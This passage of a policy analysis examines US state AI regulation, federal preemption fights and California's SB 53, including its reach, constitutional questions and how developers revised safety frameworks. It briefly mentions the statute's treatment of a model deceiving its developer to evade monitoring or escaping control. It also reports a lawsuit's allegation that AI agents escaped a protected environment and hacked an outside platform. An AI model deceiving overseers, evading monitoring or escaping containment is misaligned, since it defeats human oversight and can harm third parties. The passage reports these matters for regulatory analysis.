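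The same opponents objected again. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced a letter to congressional leaders dated November 25, and a group of House members sent another the next day (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure and that Republicans would look for another. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* attributes the withdrawal to strong public opposition. Senate procedure was probably also a reason, because the defense bill can be filibustered and therefore needs Democratic votes, and a disputed AI provision could have held up the whole bill.

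Congress never voted on this second attempt, so there is no record of how many members would have backed it. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws nine days after Scalise's remarks.

### How many state laws bind AI companies?

Supporters of both attempts pointed to the number of state AI bills. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, published the fullest version of their case in November 2025. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. He predicted that every state could pass two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with other states' laws, until innovation slowed "to a crawl".

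His count came from a National Conference of State Legislatures list that covers far more than rules for companies. Only 10.5 percent of the listed bills fell under private-sector use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025). That figure probably understates the share affecting companies, because health care bills, which are counted separately, can bind private insurers and hospitals.

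The legislative tracking firm MultiState reported a similar total in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), with 1,136 bills and 136 laws by November 21. Of those laws, 110 put no mandate on private companies that build AI or use it in their business. Many of these restricted deepfakes, some governed only public agencies, and others took steps such as creating a study group. Of the 26 that did bind companies, 15 were narrow rules for businesses using AI in a particular field, such as health insurance, utilities or food delivery. The firm classed only four, including SB 53, as broad mandates on developers.

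*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), published in April 2026 by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, examined 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, excluding those on self-driving cars. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, contained specific rules for AI developers or the businesses using their products. The others included updates to child pornography laws and state budgets with money for AI research.

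| Count | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws binding private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | 2025, data to July 10 | 1,134 | 131 | Not separated |
| MultiState, November | 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 26 |
| MultiState, year-end | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 28 |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025, to early fall | 210 | About 9 percent | 11, with 9 more awaiting a decision |
| Hayden | 2023–2025 | Not counted | 276 | 33 |

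The totals differ mainly because they include different bills. MultiState counts bills on robotaxis, facial recognition and spending on AI education as "AI-related", and its total of introduced bills counts a bill twice when New York's two chambers introduce the same text. Gluck and colleagues found 210 bills, while others found more than a thousand, because they started with bills likely to affect how companies operate and so dropped changes to criminal law and bills that mention AI only in passing.

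The smaller counts also depend on judgment. MultiState counted 26 laws from 13 states in 2025 alone, while Hayden found laws of this kind in only 12 states over three years that included 2025, so Hayden must have left out some laws that MultiState included. Some cases are debatable, such as a New Mexico law on MultiState's list that requires the state's nursing board to write standards for AI in nursing. A reasonable count could be somewhat above 33, but far below a thousand.

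One broad law can cost a company more than thirty narrow ones, so counting laws doesn't settle whether they are a burden. Several states can also pass laws on the same subject without creating a patchwork, if one policy satisfies them all. Nebraska bars health insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm's decision, and Maryland and Texas have similar rules. An insurer that has a person review every denial comes close to complying with all three.

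Therapy chatbots are a better example for the industry to use. Illinois requires a licensed professional to provide therapy, including therapy offered online through AI. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and protect users' data. A company can obey both laws only by keeping its chatbot out of Illinois. Wagener's article has no such example. It warns that companies "could have to certify one model for California and another for New York" without naming two enacted laws that would require it.

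At the end of 2025, only California and New York had frontier safety laws, so the patchwork for frontier models was small. The stronger complaint against those laws is that one large state could set the rules for everyone, which is almost the opposite of the patchwork argument.

### The $600 billion estimate

Wagener also claimed that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Six months earlier, during the fight over the first moratorium, his CCIA paper *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. Both estimates combine savings on federal contracts with higher tax revenue, but they rest on different assumptions.

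| Assumption or result | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra AI adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years due to preemption | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Federal tax share of that GDP | 17% | 17.3% |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
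| **Total** | **$269 billion** | **$600 billion** |

The contract savings come from multiplying the first two rows, which in November gives a 3 percent gain on $1.3 trillion of spending. The 20 percent increase in adoption is Wagener's own assumption about the effect of uniform rules.

The tax revenue estimate makes up more than nine-tenths of the November total and has weaker support. Wagener started with a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. He treated that whole gain as the effect of preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if Congress didn't block state laws. Yet he wrote only that "most" of the benefits would arrive later without preemption.

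If state laws instead held back a tenth of AI's contribution, preemption would bring in about $56 billion in taxes over the decade. That tenth is as arbitrary as Wagener's assumption, because neither of his estimates measures what any state law costs. AI may well add much more than 1.5 percent to the economy, which would make even a small delay expensive, but someone would still have to show that state laws cause one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the estimate relies on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

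Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber of Commerce, cited a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. Colorado had postponed the law to June 2026, so nobody could yet check the projection against results. No other state enacted a similar law on algorithmic discrimination in 2025, which makes Colorado a poor guide to what other states were doing.

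### After the defeats

States remained free to regulate AI and continued to do so. By July 1, 2026, they had enacted 109 more AI laws, slightly behind the previous year's pace, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump's push to stop patchwork* concluded that federal pressure had probably changed which kinds of bills passed more than how many passed.

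Congress might still accept some forms of preemption. Blackburn wanted federal protections first, and the attorneys general complained that the moratorium had none. Hayden, who disputes the patchwork claim, still considers a narrow federal override useful. These critics might accept a law that replaced state rules with federal duties of similar strength. Sponsors of the main House bill in 2026 have proposed safety duties for developers along with limits on the states.

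At a Washington panel in May 2026, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said that because state laws differ, "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reported. His warning applies mainly to subjects like hiring software and chatbots. Frontier safety laws would be easier to replace because the three states' versions are so similar.

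## California's SB 53: what it requires and how far it reaches

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier safety law. In 2024 the legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

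Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He then asked a group of experts to propose a framework. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) stressed transparency and whistleblower protections. The experts also expected California's choices to influence global standards for frontier AI.

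Wiener based SB 53 on that report, then cut the bill back to reduce opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis, lists the concessions. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, supported it. CCIA, the trade association behind the $600 billion estimate, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He called it a blueprint for other states and spoke of California's role in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders."

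### Who has to comply

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a small lab inside a big company bears the full set of duties.

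The law does not cover models trained with less computing power than its threshold, however capable they are. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover bias, job losses or chatbots that harm individual children.

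### What they have to do

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Report with each new model | Release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to make contact | Summarize risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No extra duty |
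| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state a summary of catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation and no contracts that silence them | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | None about whether the company follows its framework |

Developers can include the model report in the longer "system card" that many of them already publish with a new model. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

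The summaries about internal use cover a risk that a release report would miss, since a company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it. These summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and, like incident reports, are exempt from public records requests. The public will get only an annual report with anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The same is true of theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true also counts. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

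This leaves out some events that most people would call serious. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against the largest developers, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside online platform. On the most natural reading of the statute, a company would have to report such a break-in only if it hurt someone, contributed to a catastrophe, or involved the kind of deception described above.

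The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but the final law does not. Protected employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

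### A company's own rules become binding

A safety framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses the content. According to the Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. But a large developer that breaks its published framework violates state law.

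Suppose a company writes in its framework that outside biologists will test any model that scores above a certain level on questions about pathogens. If it then releases such a model untested, the attorney general can sue. If it had written only that it would "consider" outside testing where appropriate, the state would have very little to enforce. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. It also lets them weaken the framework later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The check on this is that customers, reporters and legislators can compare the two versions.

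SB 53 lets California enforce each developer's public promises, but it doesn't set a common safety level that developers must meet, in the state or elsewhere. Those promises usually concern the model itself, which is the same in Ohio as in California, so enforcing them can also affect people in other states.

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's fines, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must report incidents and describe their new models, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. Employees of both large and small developers can sue over retaliation.

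The act also doesn't let the state block or recall a model. The nonprofits behind the November 2026 complaint are seeking a similar restriction under California's general law against unfair competition. They asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, the Associated Press reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, published by Boston 25 News.

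### Developers outside California

The definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company is based, where it trained the model or whether any Californian uses it. The legislature has written a narrower AI law, which the official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* describes as applying to systems made publicly available to Californians.

Read literally, SB 53 would require a safety framework from a large Seattle developer with no customers in California, but a court probably wouldn't apply it that way. California courts presume that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct entirely outside the state unless it made that clear. Due process under the Fourteenth Amendment also limits when a state's courts can hear a case against an out-of-state company. A company can be sued on any claim where it is incorporated or headquartered, but elsewhere generally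 only on claims connected with its own dealings in that state.

This hardly matters for most of the largest developers, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California. If one of them moved to Texas and kept selling subscriptions to Californians, California's attorney general could still argue that a missing report on a new model was connected to those sales. That argument would be harder to make about the quarterly summaries, which concern models that the company might use only in Texas.

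SB 53 would be hardest to enforce against a foreign developer, such as a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and has no office or bank account in the United States. California would have to show that the company had directed its business at the state, then find assets from which to collect the fine, since foreign courts generally refuse to enforce another government's penalties. Regardless of the law's definitions, California's ability to enforce it depends mostly on developers' presence and customers in the state.

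### Making room for federal rules

The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard is then in compliance with the state's incident reporting rules.

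If the developer breaks the federal standard after making that declaration, it also violates SB 53. California's attorney general could therefore enforce even voluntary federal guidance against the companies that chose it. Developers can't substitute a federal standard for SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, model reports or whistleblower protection, so a federal incident-reporting law without a preemption clause would leave most of SB 53 in force.

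SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, which the Supremacy Clause would require anyway, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. It overrides any city or county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The industry wants Congress to override state laws in roughly the same way.

### The Constitution and California's pork

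Without a federal statute, the main constitutional threat to SB 53 is the dormant Commerce Clause, whose central rule bars states from favoring their own businesses over those of other states. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, told Axios that the argument against state AI laws seems to require such discrimination (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, 2025). SB 53 applies equally to companies everywhere, and its heaviest burden falls on those in California.

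A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a law with only incidental effects on interstate trade stands unless its burden on that trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." In *Pike*, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona requirement that growers pack their cantaloupes in the state, which was mainly meant to improve the reputation of Arizona growers.

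The Supreme Court considered a case much closer to SB 53 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Most of the farms were in other states, so the rule was bound to change how farmers there raised pigs. The producers argued that a state may not control business beyond its borders, and that their costs far outweighed any benefit to Californians.

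All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it has a large practical effect in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many state laws, perhaps most, have such effects in an interconnected national market. The Court split on the balancing test. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against money. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate trade, because they could convert all their farms, keep separate herds for California, or stop selling there. The other four justices would have let the lawsuit continue.

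Barrett agreed with the four dissenters that the burden could be substantial, and voted against the producers only because she thought it could not be weighed against the law's benefits. Six justices wanted to keep the balancing test, so a company challenging SB 53 could still use it, but would have to show more than the expense of changing its methods.

### Andreessen Horowitz's argument

The best-known case against state AI laws on these grounds comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and would benefit from lighter regulation of them. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) made the case in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published on the firm's website four weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. They discussed New York's frontier bill, a California bill on automated decisions and Colorado's AI Act, but not SB 53.

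Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI companies lack the choices that pork producers had. Pork producers could keep a separate herd for California, leave that market, or raise prices to cover their costs. An AI developer can't write a safety policy that covers only the risks in one state, or stop people in a particular state from using a model it has published openly, and many AI products are free. Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt the benefits, because a malicious developer could complete the procedures, tests and paperwork and still release something dangerous.

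Much of this argument concerns small companies, but SB 53 requires little of them. A startup that hasn't trained a frontier model has no duties under it. The point about choices is stronger. The California pork law applied to pork sold in California, so a producer could avoid it by leaving that market, but SB 53 has no wording that would let a developer do the same.

The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, makes a related objection to SB 53 specifically. It considers the law particularly open to challenge because the law regulates labs before they deploy anything in the state, while its protection for residents is diffuse.

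Critics can also cite a 2025 ruling in which the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales between companies in other states. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for a startup lobby, relies on that ruling and on a footnote in *Ross* about the territorial limits of state power, which distinguishes laws that directly regulate people with no connection to the state. SB 53's constitutional weak point, if it has one, is probably an attempt to enforce it against a company that does no business in California. A court could reject that attempt and leave the law in force for everyone else.

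### The replies

Law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh give the strongest scholarly answer to the patchwork complaint in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, which is about state internet laws in general. They argue that the Constitution does not protect a company's wish to run one uniform national business. Their main precedent is *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's ban on oil producers running gas stations even though it disrupted Exxon's national marketing. Goldsmith and Volokh read *Ross* as extending that principle to goods that move between states. They also doubt that a separate rule against inconsistent state laws survived *Ross*, which weakens the patchwork complaint as a legal argument.

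Another part of their reasoning helps SB 53 less. They think states can regulate the internet partly because companies can now tell where users are and treat them differently by location, but they add that a law should excuse a company that makes reasonable efforts to keep the forbidden content out of the state. SB 53 has no such excuse, because its duties don't depend on having users in California. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (Harvard Law Review, 2026) likewise defends state AI laws on the ground that companies can adapt their products state by state. A company can change a chatbot's warnings for each state, but it can't do the same with a description of how it tests its models.

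However, extending a duty to publish beyond California costs a company almost nothing, so a challenger would have to persuade a judge that the expense of writing the documents is itself clearly excessive for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI replies directly to Andreessen Horowitz in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025). He treats the claim that safety rules bring few benefits as a policy judgment, which under *Ross* belongs to voters and legislators. He notes that even in the cantaloupe case, the Court set safety laws apart as an area where it had long accepted local regulation. He also describes SB 53 as requiring safety protocols "of the sort that every frontier developer already creates and publishes." A law that adds so little to existing practice is easier to defend in court.

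Some opponents seem to accept that the existing doctrine won't be enough. In the Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published in July 2026, Kevin Frazier acknowledges that *Ross* narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause. He proposes that courts instead ask whether a state law undermines the conditions for a functioning union, though no court is bound to adopt this test.

### Lawsuits so far

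Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 by early December 2026, so no judge has ruled on these arguments as applied to it. In one of the nearest cases, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block a separate California law that makes AI companies disclose what they trained their models on. The court refused, and California has urged the Ninth Circuit appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The outcome could matter for SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the Ninth Circuit has already found free speech problems in disclosure rules for social media.

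In April 2026 xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, this time using the dormant Commerce Clause, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Bullock had observed in December 2025 that a company facing heavy costs from a vulnerable state law could challenge it without waiting for the Justice Department. xAI has now done so twice but has not challenged SB 53, most likely because SB 53 costs a large developer too little to justify a lawsuit.

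## What AI developers changed after SB 53 took effect

Most of the largest developers responded to SB 53 by writing or revising safety documents rather than challenging the law in court. These documents can be used to test Brookings' prediction that companies were "unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states." Brookings cited California's privacy law, which is a poor example because Facebook and Google limited some of their changes to Californians. The prediction may still hold for SB 53, because its duties depend on the models a developer trains and the revenue it earns, whereas the privacy law gave rights to California residents.

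### Anthropic and OpenAI write a second policy

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic called the framework its "compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements." It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control, as well as protecting model weights and responding to incidents. Anthropic applies it to its frontier models and mentions no limit by state or type of user.

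Much of this was not new. Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages extreme risks, since September 2023. It kept the policy as a voluntary document that can go further than the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) promises such a report every three to six months. SB 53's recurring risk summaries, by contrast, are confidential and cover only models used inside the company.

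OpenAI followed on May 28, 2026, with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as the frontier AI framework that California requires. The document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework required by the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk. It reviews the framework at least once every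 12 months and publishes material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days, the same deadlines that SB 53 sets.

OpenAI's main American operating company handles compliance with California's law "for covered models in the United States", and an Irish subsidiary handles the EU's rules.

OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework can define catastrophic risk differently from the law, and it applies regardless of how much computing went into a model, so it can include models that neither California's law nor the EU's covers.

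Neither company varies its safety practices by state, but both separate their legally binding commitments from their voluntary ones. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published frontier AI framework, and each company has named a specific document for that purpose. If Anthropic skipped an outside review that it had promised only in its voluntary policy, California would struggle to call this a breach of the compliance framework, though it might still argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. People in every state can read both documents, but California can enforce the framework much more easily than the voluntary policy.

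### Google, Meta and xAI keep to one

Google has a single policy. It published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.0 a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. It covers models whose general abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models, regardless of a user's location or any computing threshold. Google does not present it as a response to California. The only reference to SB 53 in its overview is a link to Anthropic's announcement, in a footnote listing other companies' policies.

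Google's 2026 revision added some material that either California's or the EU's rules could explain, such as a fuller account of its risk management process and a short section on internal governance. In more substantial technical changes, Google now tracks some capabilities before they reach the level at which it expects severe harm, and it recommends stronger protection for dangerous models against insiders and well-funded thieves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the AI governance research organization GovAI, tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write a separate compliance framework but finds the governance section thin because Google doesn't explain who can block a release.

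Meta's revision resembles California's law more closely. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta promises to publish a report for each frontier release and explain any redactions. It also promises to assess the risks of models used inside the company and, "as appropriate", to send summaries to "relevant authorities".

Meta is also developing a way for employees to report problems anonymously, including any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses almost the same phrase. Meta promises protection from retaliation to all employees who report in good faith, while SB 53 protects only employees who work on such risks. Meta's sections on scope and governance do not limit these promises to California.

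xAI at first cited California's law and later stopped mentioning it. On December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) updated its framework, declared that it complied with SB 53 and copied the statute's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. It also set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

- On an internal test of biology and chemistry, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.
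- On MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, it must be dishonest less than half the time.

Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced this with a framework that uses the EU Code's terms, does not mention SB 53, and contains neither limit. Both versions cover xAI's models regardless of which state the user is in.

Microsoft and Amazon provide weaker evidence. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) grew out of safety commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI developers made in May 2024. The revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) appeared in February, a month after SB 53 took effect and a year after the original, so the date alone doesn't show whether the law prompted the revision. Amazon does not appear to have written a new document for SB 53, and Brookings doesn't name it among the companies the law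 covers. When Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite for dangerous capabilities in January, they used Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, a voluntary policy published for the Paris AI summit the year before.

### Which duties a company can keep inside California

None of these companies appears to have published a policy for California alone. They have little reason to, because treating Californians differently would not clearly exempt them from SB 53.

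The companies can vary their safeguards. xAI reserves the right to offer a model's full functions only to trusted partners and government agencies, and to give business customers features that it withholds from phone app users. Google can skip a full assessment for a small release to trusted testers. These differences depend on who the customer is, not which state they are in.

Some of SB 53's duties would be easier to confine to California than others.

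| Duty | Could a company confine it to California? | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No, because anyone can read it online | Published one text for everyone |
| Follow the framework when testing and securing models | Only at great expense, because it would need separate models or safeguards | Applied it to each model as a whole |
| Report on each new model | Hardly, because the report is public and the model is the same everywhere | Published one report per model, often as a system card |
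| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, because the report goes to a state office | OpenAI and xAI promise to report where a law requires it |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Yes, because the summary is confidential | Meta offers summaries to "relevant authorities" |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Partly, because employment law depends on where people work | Anthropic, Meta and xAI describe reporting channels for employees generally |

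Of the changes developers made, incident reporting extends least beyond the states that require it. OpenAI promises to determine after an incident whether any law requires a report and whether it should contact anyone else. xAI promises to inform the relevant authorities when an incident is reportable under applicable law. Neither company promises to notify a state that has no reporting law.

An engineer in Seattle may be able to use the same internal reporting channel as a colleague in San Francisco, but may not have the same right to sue over retaliation. That right comes from SB 53, and California's employment laws generally protect people who work in California. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, employers must also send covered employees a written notice of their rights every year and make sure they acknowledge it. A company could easily leave out its staff in other states when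 it sends that notice.

Brookings's prediction therefore holds for safety practices that concern the model, but not for every duty in the law. Outside California, the law mostly benefits people who use the models or read the documents, and officials in other states benefit much less.

### Why companies might have done this anyway

Voluntary safety policies were common before SB 53 took effect, so uniform practice among developers doesn't prove that California caused it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with such policies in December 2025, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. SB 53 also lets developers include the required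 model report in a system card they would have published anyway, so this requirement may have changed nothing visible.

Anthropic argued for the law by saying it would stop companies from quietly abandoning these practices once models became more capable or competition grew. If that is the law's main effect, a comparison of documents from before and after January 2026 would mostly miss it, because the effect would appear only when a company wanted to promise less. The closest test so far is xAI's removal of its numerical limits, which the law did not prevent.

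The EU's rules are a more serious rival explanation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, five months before SB 53, and are much the same as SB 53's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares American state bills with international rules and finds that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment recur in both.

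Several companies have followed the EU AI Act where it differs from SB 53. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and OpenAI's framework covers models that fall under either law. The framework would cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations only because of the AI Act.

The EU Code also requires developers to consider "harmful manipulation", such as campaigns to influence an election, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. OpenAI, Google and xAI all cover it in their frameworks. Anthropic did not list it when announcing its compliance framework in December 2025, but listed it on its transparency page in July 2026. xAI's switch to the Code's terms took effect on June 30, about a month before the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose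 models.

Bradford's theory predicts this, since a company that meets the strictest rule has usually met the others. Companies still have to satisfy both California and the EU. Brookings suggests that California would accept compliance with the EU's act in place of its own reports, but SB 53's substitution clause covers only federal standards.

California requires developers to publish their full frameworks, whereas in the EU regulators receive the full version and the public gets a summary. But OpenAI uses the same document as its full California framework and its EU summary, so California's stricter rule may not give the public much more information.

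The best evidence of California's own influence comes from Meta. In July 2025 Meta announced it would not sign the EU Code, and the three main risk areas in its framework don't include manipulation. Yet Meta promises to summarize the risks of internal use for the authorities and describes employees' reports in nearly the same words as SB 53. The AI Act binds Meta in Europe whether or not it signed the Code, and Meta had a safety policy before SB 53, so SB 53 can't be credited with the whole framework, but it probably shaped those two parts.

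It is also unclear how many models SB 53 covers. Brookings wrote that no current model met the 10^26 threshold, which would mean that the law initially applied to no one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, reported estimates in October that a few models exceeded it, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie's account better fits how quickly companies published compliance documents. Carnegie also warned that more efficient training could produce more capable and riskier models below the threshold. SB 53 would not require developers to apply their frameworks to such models.

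If Congress overrode SB 53, Google would probably keep its framework, which is older than the law. OpenAI would still need a public summary for the EU, and Anthropic would still have its voluntary policy. But all three companies could weaken their promises without having to give California a reason or risk a fine for breaking the old ones.

### Weak promises that are easy to keep

A developer can promise very little and still comply fully with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

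The published frameworks support this objection. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts, so it could ask nobody and still comply. Google recommends a security level for each kind of dangerous model. It can accept a lower level if that matches what other companies provide for similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that Google had violated this policy.

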